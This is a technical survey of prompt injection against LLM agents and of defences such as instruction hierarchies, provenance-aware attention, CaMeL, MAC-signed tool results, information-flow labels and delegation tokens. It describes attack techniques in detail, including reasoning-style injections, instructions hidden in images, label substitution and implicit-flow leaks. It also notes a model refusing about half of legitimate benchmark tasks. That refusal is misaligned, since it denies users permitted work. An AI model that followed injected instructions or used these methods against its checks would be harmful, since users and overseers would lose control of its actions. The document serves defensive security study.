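The model receives all this as a single stream of tokens. The program encloses each piece in role tags to mark where it came from. A tag names the source as system, user, tool, or the model itself. The model's reasoning usually has a different tag from its replies.

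Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe the tags as a formatting trick that was later used for security. Early models sometimes continued a question with another question, so people wrote "User:" before their question and "Assistant:" after it to get an answer. Developers then replaced these words with formal tags that software inserts and users don't control. The tags now also determine priority. System text outranks the user's, and the model should treat text from a tool as information, never as instructions.

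### Prompt injection and the three conditions for a binding

In a prompt injection, a language model obeys text from an untrusted source as if it came from someone entitled to instruct the model. OpenAI distinguishes two forms, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. In a direct injection, a user tries to override higher-priority instructions. In an indirect one, the attacker hides instructions in material that reaches the model through a tool, such as an email, a web page or a code repository. For example, Mallory might hide an order to upload passwords in a page that Alice asks her agent to summarize. If the agent obeys, Mallory has used Alice's authority without first stealing a credential.

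The agent makes a mistake similar to B's in Lowe's attack on the Needham-Schroeder protocol. The text is genuine, and a secure connection may have delivered it unaltered, but the agent acts on it as part of a conversation where it doesn't belong. This isn't strictly a context-splicing attack, because Mallory writes new text instead of moving one of Alice's messages.

A binding needs a value that differs between contexts, and a role tag can supply one. The program fetched the page itself, so it can tag the page as not coming from Alice without interpreting the text. But the tag is coarse. Like an end-point binding, it identifies a kind of source and is the same for every page and every task.

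The binding must also cover the text. No signature or MAC joins the tag to the words inside it, and none is necessary while both stay in the program's memory, provided the program stops web pages from containing working copies of the tags. The connection is looser inside the model, which first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. The word "send" has the same embedding in Alice's request as in Mallory's page. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) point out in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that, as a result, no fixed property distinguishes a trusted token from an untrusted one. The model has to work out the source from the surrounding tokens.

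Finally, something must check the value and reject a mismatch. A TLS server compares two strings and closes the connection if they differ. An ordinary language model has no such step, and whether it ignores an order inside tool tags depends on its training. The program can identify the source of every piece of text, but it relies on the model to enforce the labels, and Mallory is trying to influence that same model.

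### Delimiters and the instruction hierarchy

Early defences tried to make the boundary around untrusted text more noticeable. Delimiters mark where that text starts and ends, usually with a note telling the model to treat everything between them as data. Some versions repeat the user's request after the untrusted text. Others use random strings as delimiters, which an attacker can't guess and so can't forge, but the model can still follow instructions inside them. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) tested delimiters on the open model LLaMA-3-8B. The share of successful attacks fell from 32.5% to 11.7% on one set of tests, but only from 24.1% to 22.4% on another.

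The instruction hierarchy, proposed in 2024, instead trains the model to rank its sources. In the version that Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, use at OpenAI, system instructions come first, followed by those of the application's developer, the user and the tools. Let B_0 be the set of all possible responses and C_i the responses that satisfy the instructions of the i-th source. Working down the ranking:

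B_i = B_(i−1) ∩ C_i, if any response satisfies both

B_i = B_(i−1), otherwise

If the system prompt requires a certain file format and Alice asks for French, the model should answer in that format and in French. If the web page then asks for a different format, no response can satisfy all three, and the model should ignore the page's request. But the rule only resolves conflicts between instructions. Taken literally, it has the model obey any tool instruction that doesn't conflict with a higher-ranked one, even though a web page should have no authority to give instructions. A hidden request to send Mallory a copy of the summary might not contradict anything Alice or the operator wrote, so the model would follow it.

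Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning on conflicting instructions. A second model wrote the instructions and refined them against the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and a short program checked each response, rewarding those that followed the higher-ranking instruction. On a fixed set of injection attacks, the share that the model resisted rose from 44% to 100%. The researchers then paid 127 people to attack models on the training tasks, with bounties for success and unlimited revisions. They broke the original model on 36.2% of tasks and the trained one on 11.7%, or 7.1% when the trained model also checked its own output for violations.

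Newer models do better still. Attackers never succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, they succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts. The rate for Mythos 5 was 2.6%, which Anthropic had reported in June 2026 as the best result until then. TechRepublic reports that in OpenAI's own tests in August, 3.77% of indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, compared with about 0.05% of direct ones.

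A low attack success rate doesn't show why a model resists attacks. The model may keep track of where text came from, which Ye and colleagues call role perception, or it may have learned what attacks tend to look like, which they call attack memorization. Memorization fails against unfamiliar attacks, and it also makes a model more likely to treat legitimate requests as attacks when they resemble known ones.

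### Measuring role confusion

Ye and colleagues used probes on the models' hidden states to tell the two apart. A hidden state is the list of numbers that each layer of a language model computes for a token. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the token from those numbers, in this case its role.

Ordinary conversations are poor training material for such a probe. Text in user tags also sounds like a user, so the probe might learn the style and ignore the tag. The researchers therefore took neutral web text and placed identical passages inside each of five kinds of tag, for system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Only the tag could tell the probe which was which. For a token t with hidden state h, the probe then gives a score for each role, for example:

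reasoning score(t) = P(reasoning | h)

One test of the probe used a short conversation about growing tomatoes and the open model gpt-oss-20b. The table gives the average score of the passages the model had originally written as reasoning.

| Tags around the conversation | Reasoning score |
|---|---|
| The correct ones | 85% |
| None | 83% |
| User tags around everything | 85% |

With user tags around everything, the same passages had a user score of only 2%. The probe was trained only on tags, yet its scores depended on style and were barely affected by conflicting tags. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model represents "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" in the same way, and that style has the stronger effect when the two conflict. They call this role confusion.

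The researchers repeated the test with 200 conversations on four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. This time they put tool tags around text that users had written, which is the situation in an indirect injection. If the tags determined the user score, it would have fallen to about zero. It fell by 3 to 12 percentage points, to between 76% and 88%.

Position in the context can also outweigh a tag. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the start of the context had a system score near 100%, while a properly tagged system prompt that began at the 100th token scored about 5%.

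### From confusion to successful attacks

One group of experiments used attack text that imitated a model's own reasoning. The attack succeeded 60% of the time on average against six models that had resisted at least 96% of ordinary attacks. Rewording the text to keep its argument but remove the imitated style cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. The tests included GPT-5 and its smaller versions, and Ye and colleagues expect later models to learn to spot this particular attack.

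In the more ordinary case, an agent reads a web page containing a hidden command. The researchers kept the command fixed and varied only the text around it, in 212 ways, some of which suggested that the command came from a user. They ran 1,000 trials in which gpt-oss-20b had to summarize a page, and measured the command's user score before the model generated anything. The attack success rate was 2% among commands with the lowest scores and 70% among those with the highest. The score still predicted success after the researchers controlled for the source indicated by the surrounding text.

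The 1,000 trials all used one fairly small model. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted the probes to two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, and scored 2,000 attacks on each against 1,000 harmless texts. They measured the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless text, which would be 0.5 with random guessing.

| What the researchers measured | Model | Successful attacks | Failed attacks |
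|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to system text | Qwen | 0.822 | 0.631 |
| Resemblance to system text | Gemma | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Attention drawn away from the user's task | Qwen | 0.949 | 0.691 |
| Attention drawn away from the user's task | Gemma | 0.887 | 0.636 |

Role confusion is again associated with attack success, though only weakly on Gemma. A better sign of success is that the model draws less on the user's task when it starts its response.

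### How much weight the tag still carries

Ye and colleagues write that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's hidden states, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. A probe trained on neutral text finds the direction in which a tag moves the hidden state when nothing else differs. Style moves the state further in that direction, but the model might also record the tag somewhere this probe doesn't measure.

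Behaviour suggests that some models do use the tag. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models pairs of incompatible instructions, such as one to answer in a data format and another to answer in plain prose. They compared how often a model followed an instruction in the system prompt with how often it followed the same instruction when both were in the user's message. Putting the instruction in the system prompt made three models more likely to follow it, made no real difference in two and made three less likely to follow it. One of the three it helped was gpt-oss-20b, the model in which style had overwhelmed the tag. Within the Gemma-4 family, the benefit grew with size, from nothing in the smallest model to 45 percentage points in the largest. These conflicts were between an operator and a user over formatting, so the results may not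 apply to commands in web pages.

A model can also recognize an injection and still fail to defend against it. Gupta and Tembey cite an experiment on Qwen3-8B that examined 634 cases in which a probe had detected an injection in the model's hidden states. In 47% of them, the model explicitly identified the risk in its output but took no defensive action. A clearer label wouldn't necessarily help in those cases.

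### Provenance-Aware Transformers

The strongest reply to role confusion is to stop relying on tags in the text and build the label into the model's arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues published such a design in September 2026 under the name Provenance-Aware Transformers. The surrounding program gives every token one of four class numbers:

| Class | Source |
|---|---|
| 0 | The operator's system prompt |
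| 1 | The model's own earlier output |
| 2 | The user, and other content that the application trusts |
| 3 | Untrusted outside content |

An attacker who controls a web page can't change these numbers, because they aren't part of the text. The model uses them in two places. It first adds a learned list of numbers for the class to each token's embedding:

x = E_token + α · E_class

Here α is a learned scale that keeps the class signal strong enough to persist through later steps. With this addition, "send" in a web page no longer has the same representation as "send" in Alice's request.

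The second change concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model decides how much each token should draw on every earlier one. For tokens i and j, the model computes a query q_i and a key k_j, both lists of d numbers, and a score from them. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, with each weight proportional to e^a. The new design adds a term that depends only on the two classes, r_i and r_j:

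a_ij = q_i · k_j / √d + B(r_i, r_j)

B is a learned table with 16 entries, shared by all layers. Entries that govern how the model's own tokens or the user's tokens attend to untrusted tokens start as large negative numbers, and the rest start at zero. Including the user's tokens closes an indirect route, in which untrusted text influences the user's tokens and the model then attends to those.

Suppose the model is about to write a word, and 20 trusted and 20 untrusted tokens all have a score of 0. Each group gets half the attention. If B is −5 for the untrusted tokens, each of them counts e^(−5), or 0.0067, times as much as a trusted one, and their combined share drops to 0.7%.

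Training has two stages. The first uses 105,000 ordinary examples of conversation, mathematics and programming, with class numbers attached, to teach the model to work with the new parts. The second uses 60,200 examples, of which 24,079 contain an injected instruction that the model must ignore.

### Results beside delimiters and fine-tuning

The researchers compared the design with more than ten other defences. The table below includes SecAlign, which trains a model to prefer responses that ignore injected instructions, and plain fine-tuning, which shows what the training achieves without the new components. All figures are the percentage of attacks that succeeded against LLaMA-3-8B. Only the SEP examples resemble the training data.

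| Defence | SEP | PI-Attack | DataSentinel | Math-Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 21.3 | 24.1 | 17.2 |
| Delimiters | 11.7 | 9.0 | 22.4 | 4.1 |
| SecAlign | 2.0 | 0.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.8 | 2.3 | 8.6 | 0.3 |
| Provenance-Aware Transformers | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Plain fine-tuning accounts for most of the reduction in successful attacks on this model, and the new components stop most of the attacks that still succeed. The new components matter more on other models such as Mistral-7B, where 17.8% of the PI-Attack examples still succeeded after plain fine-tuning, compared with 0.03% with the full design. The DataSentinel column is weaker evidence than it looks, because its percentages fit a total of only 58 attacks, and zero successes in 58 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

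The researchers also tried two white-box attacks on LLaMA-3-8B, in which the attacker knows the model's weights and uses them to optimize the injected text. One succeeded 50.7% of the time against the undefended model, 3.2% after plain fine-tuning and 1.4% against the full design. The other succeeded about 48% of the time against the undefended model, 19.7% after plain fine-tuning and either 1.6% or 0.9% against the full design (the paper gives both figures). Zhang and colleagues argue that optimization can't help the attacker because no wording changes a token's class. Wording can't change the class number, but it does change q · k, which is also part of the attention score. In the example above, text that raised its own scores by 5 would cancel the bias. Longer text could have a similar effect, since 2,000 untrusted tokens beside 20 trusted ones would get 40% of the attention even with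 the bias in place. A larger bias would make both methods harder, and the white-box results suggest that the trained value is large enough to stop most attempts.

The defence depends on the bias. When the researchers set it to zero in the trained LLaMA model, 68% to 90% of attacks succeeded, far more than against the original model. The class embedding alone evidently did little, which fits the finding that a label can be present in a model without controlling its behaviour.

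### Where the tests put the label

The four models in these tests have 360 million to 8 billion parameters, while the models with role confusion have 20 to 120 billion. One of the four, Qwen2.5-7B, is also among the models in which Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that the system prompt backfired. Larger models may already benefit more from ordinary tags, so the new components might add less.

A more serious doubt is that, in the training data and the SEP tests, Zhang and colleagues gave the untrusted label, class 3, only to the instruction they had injected into a document, and left the rest of the document in class 2. In practice, Mallory doesn't mark the injected instruction. A program that could label exactly that text could delete it instead, and no attack would succeed. Zhang and colleagues don't say how they labelled the other three sets.

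Some applications have a boundary in the right place, such as a company's own form with a box for customers' comments. For web pages and emails, Zhang and colleagues suggest putting all outside content in class 3, though they acknowledge that the design suppresses legitimate text in that class as much as an attack. The agent then has to use a page that its attention mostly skips. If Alice wants a summary of a web page, the program can put the page in class 3 and risk a poor summary, or put it in class 2 and lose the protection.

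The published tests don't measure that drawback. Attack success counts only whether the model followed the injected instruction, so a model that ignored the whole document would also do very well. In the usefulness test, the trained and original models answered 805 ordinary requests, and another model judged which answer was better. The trained LLaMA model won 48.8% of the time, close to an even split, but none of the requests included untrusted documents.

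Zhang and colleagues propose finer classes, or a milder bias combined with a detector that looks for instructions within the untrusted text. Finer classes help if some outside sources are trustworthy, but not when the task is about an untrusted page. The detector would have to judge the text by its content, which the labels were supposed to make unnecessary.

### Labelling the whole document

In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) had already tried labeling all the data without changing attention. Their method groups the numbers in each data token's embedding into pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). Instructions keep their normal embeddings. From the first layer, the model can then identify which tokens are data, and it can still process them in full.

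The models stayed about as useful as before, but the protection was modest. The baseline models already had delimiters and a prompt explaining which part was data. Compared with them, average attack success fell from 45.6% to 28.1% on one set of injection tests and from 45% to 36% on another. An older method, which adds a learned offset to the data's embeddings much as Zhang and colleagues add one for each class, barely improved on the baseline. Zverev and colleagues used no attack examples in training, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the later ones. They also tested only single exchanges, not agents that work through many steps.

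Rotation marks a page as data, but the model may still follow instructions in it. The attention bias makes this unlikely by reducing how much the model draws on the page, but it can't suppress the page's commands without also suppressing its facts.

Pant and colleagues argue that no method of this kind can give a perfect guarantee. Suppose somebody tries to tell from a token's internal representation whether its source was trusted, and both are equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is:

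error = (1 − TV) / 2

TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of representations, which is 0 if they are identically distributed and 1 if they never overlap. At 0.9, the best possible judge is wrong 5% of the time. In an ordinary model the embeddings overlap because trusted and untrusted text use the same words. Class embeddings and rotation can remove that overlap at the first step. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the representations overlap in later layers. Their other premise is harder to avoid. Untrusted text can affect a decision whenever its attention weight is above zero, and a finite bias never makes that weight exactly zero.

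The argument rules out certainty but sets no lower limit on the rate of successful attacks. It doesn't apply to models with a hard mask, which blocks all attention to untrusted text, but an agent with such a mask couldn't summarize Alice's page. It also doesn't apply to systems in which separate software, which the model's hidden states can't affect, decides whether a tool call may go ahead.

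## Checking provenance outside the model, at the tool call

Ordinary software can enforce source labels even if the model ignores them. The software records where each value came from and checks that record whenever the model calls a sensitive tool. If the call depends on an untrusted source, such as Mallory's web page, the software refuses it, even if the page has fooled the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) compares this to an operating system, which assumes that any program it runs may be hostile and checks the program's requests from outside.

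### CaMeL's plan and labels

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, builds on Simon Willison's proposal to use one language model for planning and another for reading untrusted text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) both describe the design. Suppose Alice asks an agent to find the notes from her last meeting and email a summary to Bob:

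1. A planning model, which sees only Alice's request and descriptions of the tools, writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarized and emails the summary to Bob.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It keeps the notes in a variable that the planning model never sees.
3. A quarantined model, which can't call tools, reads the notes and writes the summary.
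4. Before the interpreter sends the email, a policy checks the labels on the address and the text, and allows or denies the call.

If the notes contain a hidden instruction from Mallory to forward them elsewhere, the summary may be wrong, but the program still sends only one email, to Bob.

The labels matter when the plan uses untrusted data in a tool call. If Alice asks the agent to send the summary to "the address in the notes", the plan is correct, but Mallory may have written the address. An ordinary language model has no separate check on the values it passes to a tool. Here, each value is labeled with its sources and the people who may read it, so a policy can refuse an address that came from the notes, or refuse to send private text to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

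The protection is weaker if the plan leaves too many choices to be made while it runs. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on a set of banking tasks, one of which was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two runs with the policies switched off, the planning model wrote a loop with an instruction for each tool, so Mallory could use text in the file to choose which tools were called.

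### The cost in completed tasks

The planning model has to write its program before any data has been read, so it needs to know the format of each tool's output in advance and can't add a step when the data shows that one is necessary. The table gives the share of harmless tasks that agents completed. The GPT-4o results come from *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026), and the others from Peters-Gill and colleagues. AgentDojo is a widely used set of prompt injection tests, AgentDyn has more open-ended tasks, and MultiAgentDojo divides AgentDojo's tools among several agents.

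| Test | Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 79% | 53% |
| AgentDyn | GPT-4o | 53% | 0% |
| MultiAgentDojo | GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| MultiAgentDojo | GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| MultiAgentDojo | Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% |

The Fable 5 figures cover only 45 of the 97 tasks. The model refused the rest, perhaps because they looked like a security test. Stronger models generally lose less, but on a set of industrial maintenance tasks, Fable 5 fell from 88.4% to 67.0%, while GPT-5.5 fell from 87.5% to 82.1%.

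Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off the policies at the tool calls, so their figures reflect only the performance lost by planning in advance. Policies reduce performance further. In the banking tests by Garby and colleagues, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs with policies on, about half as many as without them. It blocked every attack, but the policies were so strict that they made many tasks impossible.

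### Where labels get lost

Tracking labels correctly is harder than it looks. Suppose a plan contains these steps, and the account balance carries a label that forbids sending it to outsiders:

1. Set both "rich" and "poor" to true.
2. If the balance is above £10,000, set "poor" to false.
3. If "poor" is true, set "rich" to false.
4. If "rich" is true, send Mallory an email.

If the balance is high, step 2 changes "poor" and gives it the secret label. The interpreter then skips step 3, so "rich" keeps its original public label and the policy allows the email. If the balance is low, step 3 sets "rich" to false and no email goes out. Mallory can tell from this whether the balance is above £10,000. CaMeL has this gap because it updates labels only on the branch the program takes. The trick dates from the 1970s. Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents, with a machine-checked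 proof that its labels don't miss such flows.

Labels can also get lost between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents, with one coordinating, one reading a database and one sending notifications. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, but an attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents kept to their plans. However, the coordinator put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent's planning model read the hidden instruction and added the email to its plan. Each agent was secure on its own, and the flaw came from combining them, as it does when a phone login runs inside PEAP.

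In their repair, a request between agents has one field for instructions and another for data. The interpreter refuses any instruction text that depends on a tool's output, and the data keeps its labels when it reaches the next agent. The researchers ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and none with the repair. The repair reduced task completion further, from 38.1% to 24.7% for GPT-4.1 and from 73.2% to 66.0% for GPT-5.5. It made no difference for Fable 5 on the tasks that model didn't refuse.

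### Decode-time provenance binding

In *Agentic AI Defense*, Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) add cryptography to the labels. Their design is for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard through which agents find and call tools. It addresses an attack in which Mallory hides an instruction inside an image, such as the logo in an email signature. Software that scans the email's text for suspicious instructions misses it. Later, an image-analysis tool extracts the hidden text, and one agent passes it to the others as an ordinary result.

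All tool calls go through a layer of MCP software, which the design assumes Mallory can't compromise. Whenever a tool returns a result, this layer creates a record and computes a MAC on it:

tag = HMAC(k, payload || tool || label || provenance || dependencies)

The payload is the returned text, and the provenance field describes how it was produced. The dependencies are the earlier results that the tool used as input. The label is "untrusted" if the tool extracts hidden or encoded content, or if any dependency is untrusted. Only the layer has the key k, so an agent that changes the label to "trusted" can't compute a matching tag.

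### Substituting a valid label

A compromised agent can get around the MAC without changing any record:

1. The agent reads a harmless configuration file and receives a valid record with the label "trusted".
2. A tool extracts Mallory's hidden order to export the company's secrets. The layer correctly labels that text "untrusted".
3. The agent obeys the order but presents the configuration file's record as the source of the call.

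The tag is correct and the label is "trusted", so a verifier that checks only the record allows the export. This is a context-splicing attack in the strict sense, because the agent has moved an authenticated record to an unrelated call. The MAC covers the value's origin but not the call in which the agent uses it. The phone login in PEAP had the same kind of gap.

Yocam and colleagues repair this with a ledger that agents can't edit. Agents receive only reference numbers for tool results, and the layer keeps the records. For each agent's context, the ledger also lists every piece of untrusted text that has entered it. Before a critical call, the layer does the following:

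1. It looks up the references and traces their dependencies back to the origins.
2. It recomputes each tag.
3. It refuses the call if any record is missing, altered or untrusted.
4. It refuses the call if untrusted text has entered the agent's context and nobody has cleared it.

The last step stops the substitution. The configuration file's record passes, but whatever the agent presents, the ledger shows that the agent also received the hidden text.

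The researchers removed parts of the design to find out what each does. In the table, the forged label goes to a remote verifier that can check tags but has no access to the ledger.

| Design | Substituted label | Forged label |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Blocked | Blocked |
| Without the MAC | Blocked | Attack succeeds |
| Without the ledger | Attack succeeds | Blocked |

A remote verifier without the ledger should therefore still accept a substituted label, although Yocam and colleagues didn't test that combination.

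### How much the tests prove

The main test used 24 payloads, made by combining three carriers with eight ways of disguising the wording. Two carriers hide text in an image's pixels, and the third hides it in the file's metadata.

| Defence | Attacks that leaked secrets |
|---|---|
| None | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| Keyword scanner | 15 of 24 (62.5%) |
| Pattern-matching parser | 15 of 24 (62.5%) |
| Decode-time provenance binding | 0 of 24 (0%) |

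The result is good evidence against the text scanners, which miss an instruction when its wording changes. It is weaker evidence for the new mechanism, which doesn't depend on wording, so the 24 payloads are close to one test repeated 24 times. A simpler tracker with neither a MAC nor a ledger also stopped all 24, so the evidence for the MAC and the ledger comes from the substitution and forgery tests.

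The protection also depends on a list of tools that extract hidden content. When one such tool was left off the list, the attack succeeded. Under the published rule, an unlisted tool's output counts as trusted unless its inputs were untrusted. This would apply even to a tool that fetches ordinary web pages. Adding that tool to the list would block every critical call after the agent had read a page.

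That drawback already appeared in the researchers' three legitimate tasks, where the layer blocked payment of an invoice whose number a tool had read from an image. The researchers then added a release path, in which a person or a policy reviews a particular value and marks it as trusted, and the ledger records the decision. This raised the number of completed tasks from two to all three. The design can't mark only part of a tool's output as trusted, so a reviewer may have to check everything the tool read from the image, not just the number.

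### Comparing calls with an authorization graph

AuthGraph, a system by Wang and colleagues, checks the source of each tool-call argument. Before the agent reads any outside data, a planner that sees only the user's request and the list of tools builds an authorization graph. This graph contains the expected tool calls and, for each sensitive argument, the tools that may supply it. A second graph records what the agent did, and a checker compares the two.

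In their example, the user asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel for a conference. A hotel listing contains an instruction to use the flight code EVIL-123. Booking a flight is part of the task, so a check on the tool's name alone would allow the call. But the authorization graph requires the code to come from the flight search. The checker finds only FL-456 and FL-789 in the results of that search and refuses the booking.

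On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AuthGraph reduced successful attacks from 40% to 1%, while task completion fell from 79% to 76%. On AgentDyn, where CaMeL completed no tasks, AuthGraph completed 51%, and 2% of attacks succeeded. AuthGraph took 1.9 times as long as an undefended agent, compared with 9.2 times for CaMeL.

AuthGraph gives a weaker guarantee in exchange. A language model still judges the unclear cases, such as whether an unexpected call is a reasonable extra step. The source rule also resembles an end-point binding, because it identifies the tool that supplied a value but treats all of that tool's results alike. So if Mallory plants a false flight in the flight search results, it passes the check.

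*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes ProvenanceGuard, which uses a similar comparison to catch an agent's own mistakes, such as sending Daniel $30 when the user wanted to request $30 from him. Language models check whether the context supports the choice of tool, its arguments and the agent's interpretation of the request. On one set of tests, ProvenanceGuard let through 2.1% of mistaken actions, compared with 44.3% for a plain language-model judge. The improvement was smaller on another set, from 32.4% to 18.7%.

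Some harmful calls have no argument to trace. In an example from *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a web page makes an agent register an attacker's key for a code repository, fetch received emails, verify the account and clear its own working memory. Fetching the emails and clearing the memory take no arguments, so a graph of data dependencies doesn't connect them to the page. AgentTracer reconstructs such attacks afterwards from logs, using the model's recorded reasoning. To block the calls, a checker needs a list of expected calls, like AuthGraph's, or a label on the agent's whole context, like the one in Yocam and colleagues' ledger.

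### Why labels spread

Labelling the whole context is the cautious choice, because once a model has read untrusted text, anything it writes may depend on that text. No method yet reliably identifies which inputs influenced a particular output, so *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that, for now, the output has to carry the labels of all the inputs.

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, write a label as a pair (R, t), where R is the set of people who may read the data and t is its level of trust. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets this label:

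(R ∩ R′, min(t, t′))

Suppose Alice's agent reads a trusted budget that Alice, Bob and Carol may see, and then an untrusted web page that anyone may see. Everything it writes from then on is untrusted and may go only to Alice, Bob and Carol. If it then opens a personnel file that only Alice and Dan may see, its output may go only to Alice. The agent can no longer email Bob a summary of the budget, even if the summary uses nothing from the personnel file. It also can't make a payment that requires trusted data. Reading more data can only shorten the list of allowed recipients or lower the level of trust, so it can never make a refused call acceptable.

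Dividing the work among several agents slows the spread of sensitive labels. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated thousands of tasks and measured the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. Labels spread less with more agents, and when agents could contact each other directly, because any agent that relays data picks up its label. Assigning the sensitive tools to a few agents also helped. But monitoring direct connections takes more work as agents are added, since linking every pair requires 10 connections for five agents and 190 for 20.

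Labels kept spreading even in an ideal arrangement with exactly the connections each task required. The simulation contained no language models, so its percentages may not carry over to real agents. But the general result follows from the rule itself, because nothing in the simulation ever removed a label. Gregory and colleagues conclude that good design can't replace a way of clearing labels.

Another approach is to pass on a label only if the data seems to have influenced the output. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), one such method agreed with the cautious rule in at least 85% of cases and labelled much less data unnecessarily. However, it gives up the guarantee because it may miss an input that influenced the output.

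### Clearing a label

Kravchenko and colleagues offer two main ways to continue after a refusal. A person or an automatic rule can approve the exact call, including its arguments. The approval doesn't change any labels, and the agent can't reuse it for another call. The approval is therefore bound to the action it authorizes, unlike the records in decode-time provenance binding.

The agent can also have a temporary copy of itself read the untrusted material. The copy can return only an answer from a fixed set, such as yes or no, and the material never enters the main agent's context. Mallory can make the copy give the wrong answer but can't pass an instruction through it. In tests of the whole system, agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs.

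Garby and colleagues let the planning model mark in advance which untrusted values the program may treat as trusted. Their agent completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. Both failures involved the same task, in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill described in a file. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. If the agent hadn't been allowed to trust the file, it would have blocked the attack, but it couldn't have paid the genuine bill either. A label that names the file as the source can't be used to tell the two requests apart, because both would come from that file.

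*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signatures could inform such decisions. For example, an agent might trust documentation more if the software's maintainer signed it. If the company that issued the bill had signed it, checking the signature would have exposed the replacement. But a signature shows only who wrote a text, and somebody still has to decide what that author may tell the agent to do.

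## Signed instructions and delegation between agents

The authority to pay a bill has to come from the customer, even if the company has signed the bill. A delegation token records that authority. It is a signed statement in which a person or agent authorizes another agent to do specified things. It is the closest counterpart to channel binding among the defences for agents, because a token should be useless to another agent, in another session or for another task.

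### Authority to pay one bill

Suppose Alice owes her electricity company £80 and signs the words "Pay my electricity bill". Her agent shows the signed instruction to her bank, which makes the payment. Mallory's agent finds a copy of the instruction in a log and presents it to a second bank where Alice has an account, along with Mallory's account number. The signature is genuine and the words don't exclude this use, so the second bank pays Mallory.

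To prevent this, Alice's signature has to cover more than the words:

| Field | Value in this example | Splice it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's public key | The key of Alice's agent | Another agent presents a copy |
| Recipient | Alice's first bank | Someone presents the token at another bank |
| Task | Pay £80 to the electricity company for invoice 1047 | An agent uses the token for another payee, amount or bill |
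| Session | 5831 | An agent carries the token into another session |
| Expiry | 6 p.m. today | Someone uses an old copy next month |
| Single-use number | 90217 | An agent makes the same payment twice |
| Previous link | A hash of the authorization behind this one | An agent attaches the token to a broader authorization |

The public key helps only if the bank makes the agent prove that it holds the matching secret key, for example by signing a fresh challenge together with the payment request. Otherwise the token is a bearer token, which anyone who obtains it can use. DPoP addresses this weakness for ordinary access tokens.

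When agents delegate to each other, each signed statement needs a link to the previous one. If Alice's assistant hands the bill to a payment agent, the assistant signs a second statement that includes a hash of Alice's. Without the hash, a dishonest payment agent could combine the assistant's statement with a different statement Alice signed, such as permission to manage all her household bills.

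The bank must also check each field against its own information. It can easily check the payee and the time. To check the session, it needs its own record of the session number. To enforce single use, all the servers that might accept the token must share a list of used numbers.

### HDP: a chain of signatures within one session

Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, proposes a token format called the Human Delegation Provenance protocol. A token contains a header with the expiry time and session ID, the identity of the person, the scope of the authorization, and a chain of delegations. The scope includes the person's intent in ordinary words and may list the permitted tools. The issuer signs all this while the chain is still empty:

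root signature = sign(header, person, scope, empty chain)

Each agent that takes on the task then adds a hop, a record of its identity and what it intends to do:

signature on hop n = sign(root signature, hop 1, ..., hop n)

Each new signature covers the whole history, including the earlier hops' signatures, much as a TLS signature covers the handshake so far. A verifier checks the version, the expiry time, the root signature, the numbering of the hops, their signatures, the maximum number of hops and the session ID. It needs only the issuer's public key, the current session ID and the time. Dalugoda estimates that checking ten hops takes less than 2 milliseconds.

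The session check stops Mallory from using Alice's token in a session with a different ID. But in HDP, the issuer and the agent software agree on the ID beforehand rather than deriving it from the keys of a connection, and Dalugoda assumes nobody can interfere with that step. If Mallory takes part in two sessions and can choose the ID of one, Mallory can make the two IDs match, as with the session ID in older versions of TLS.

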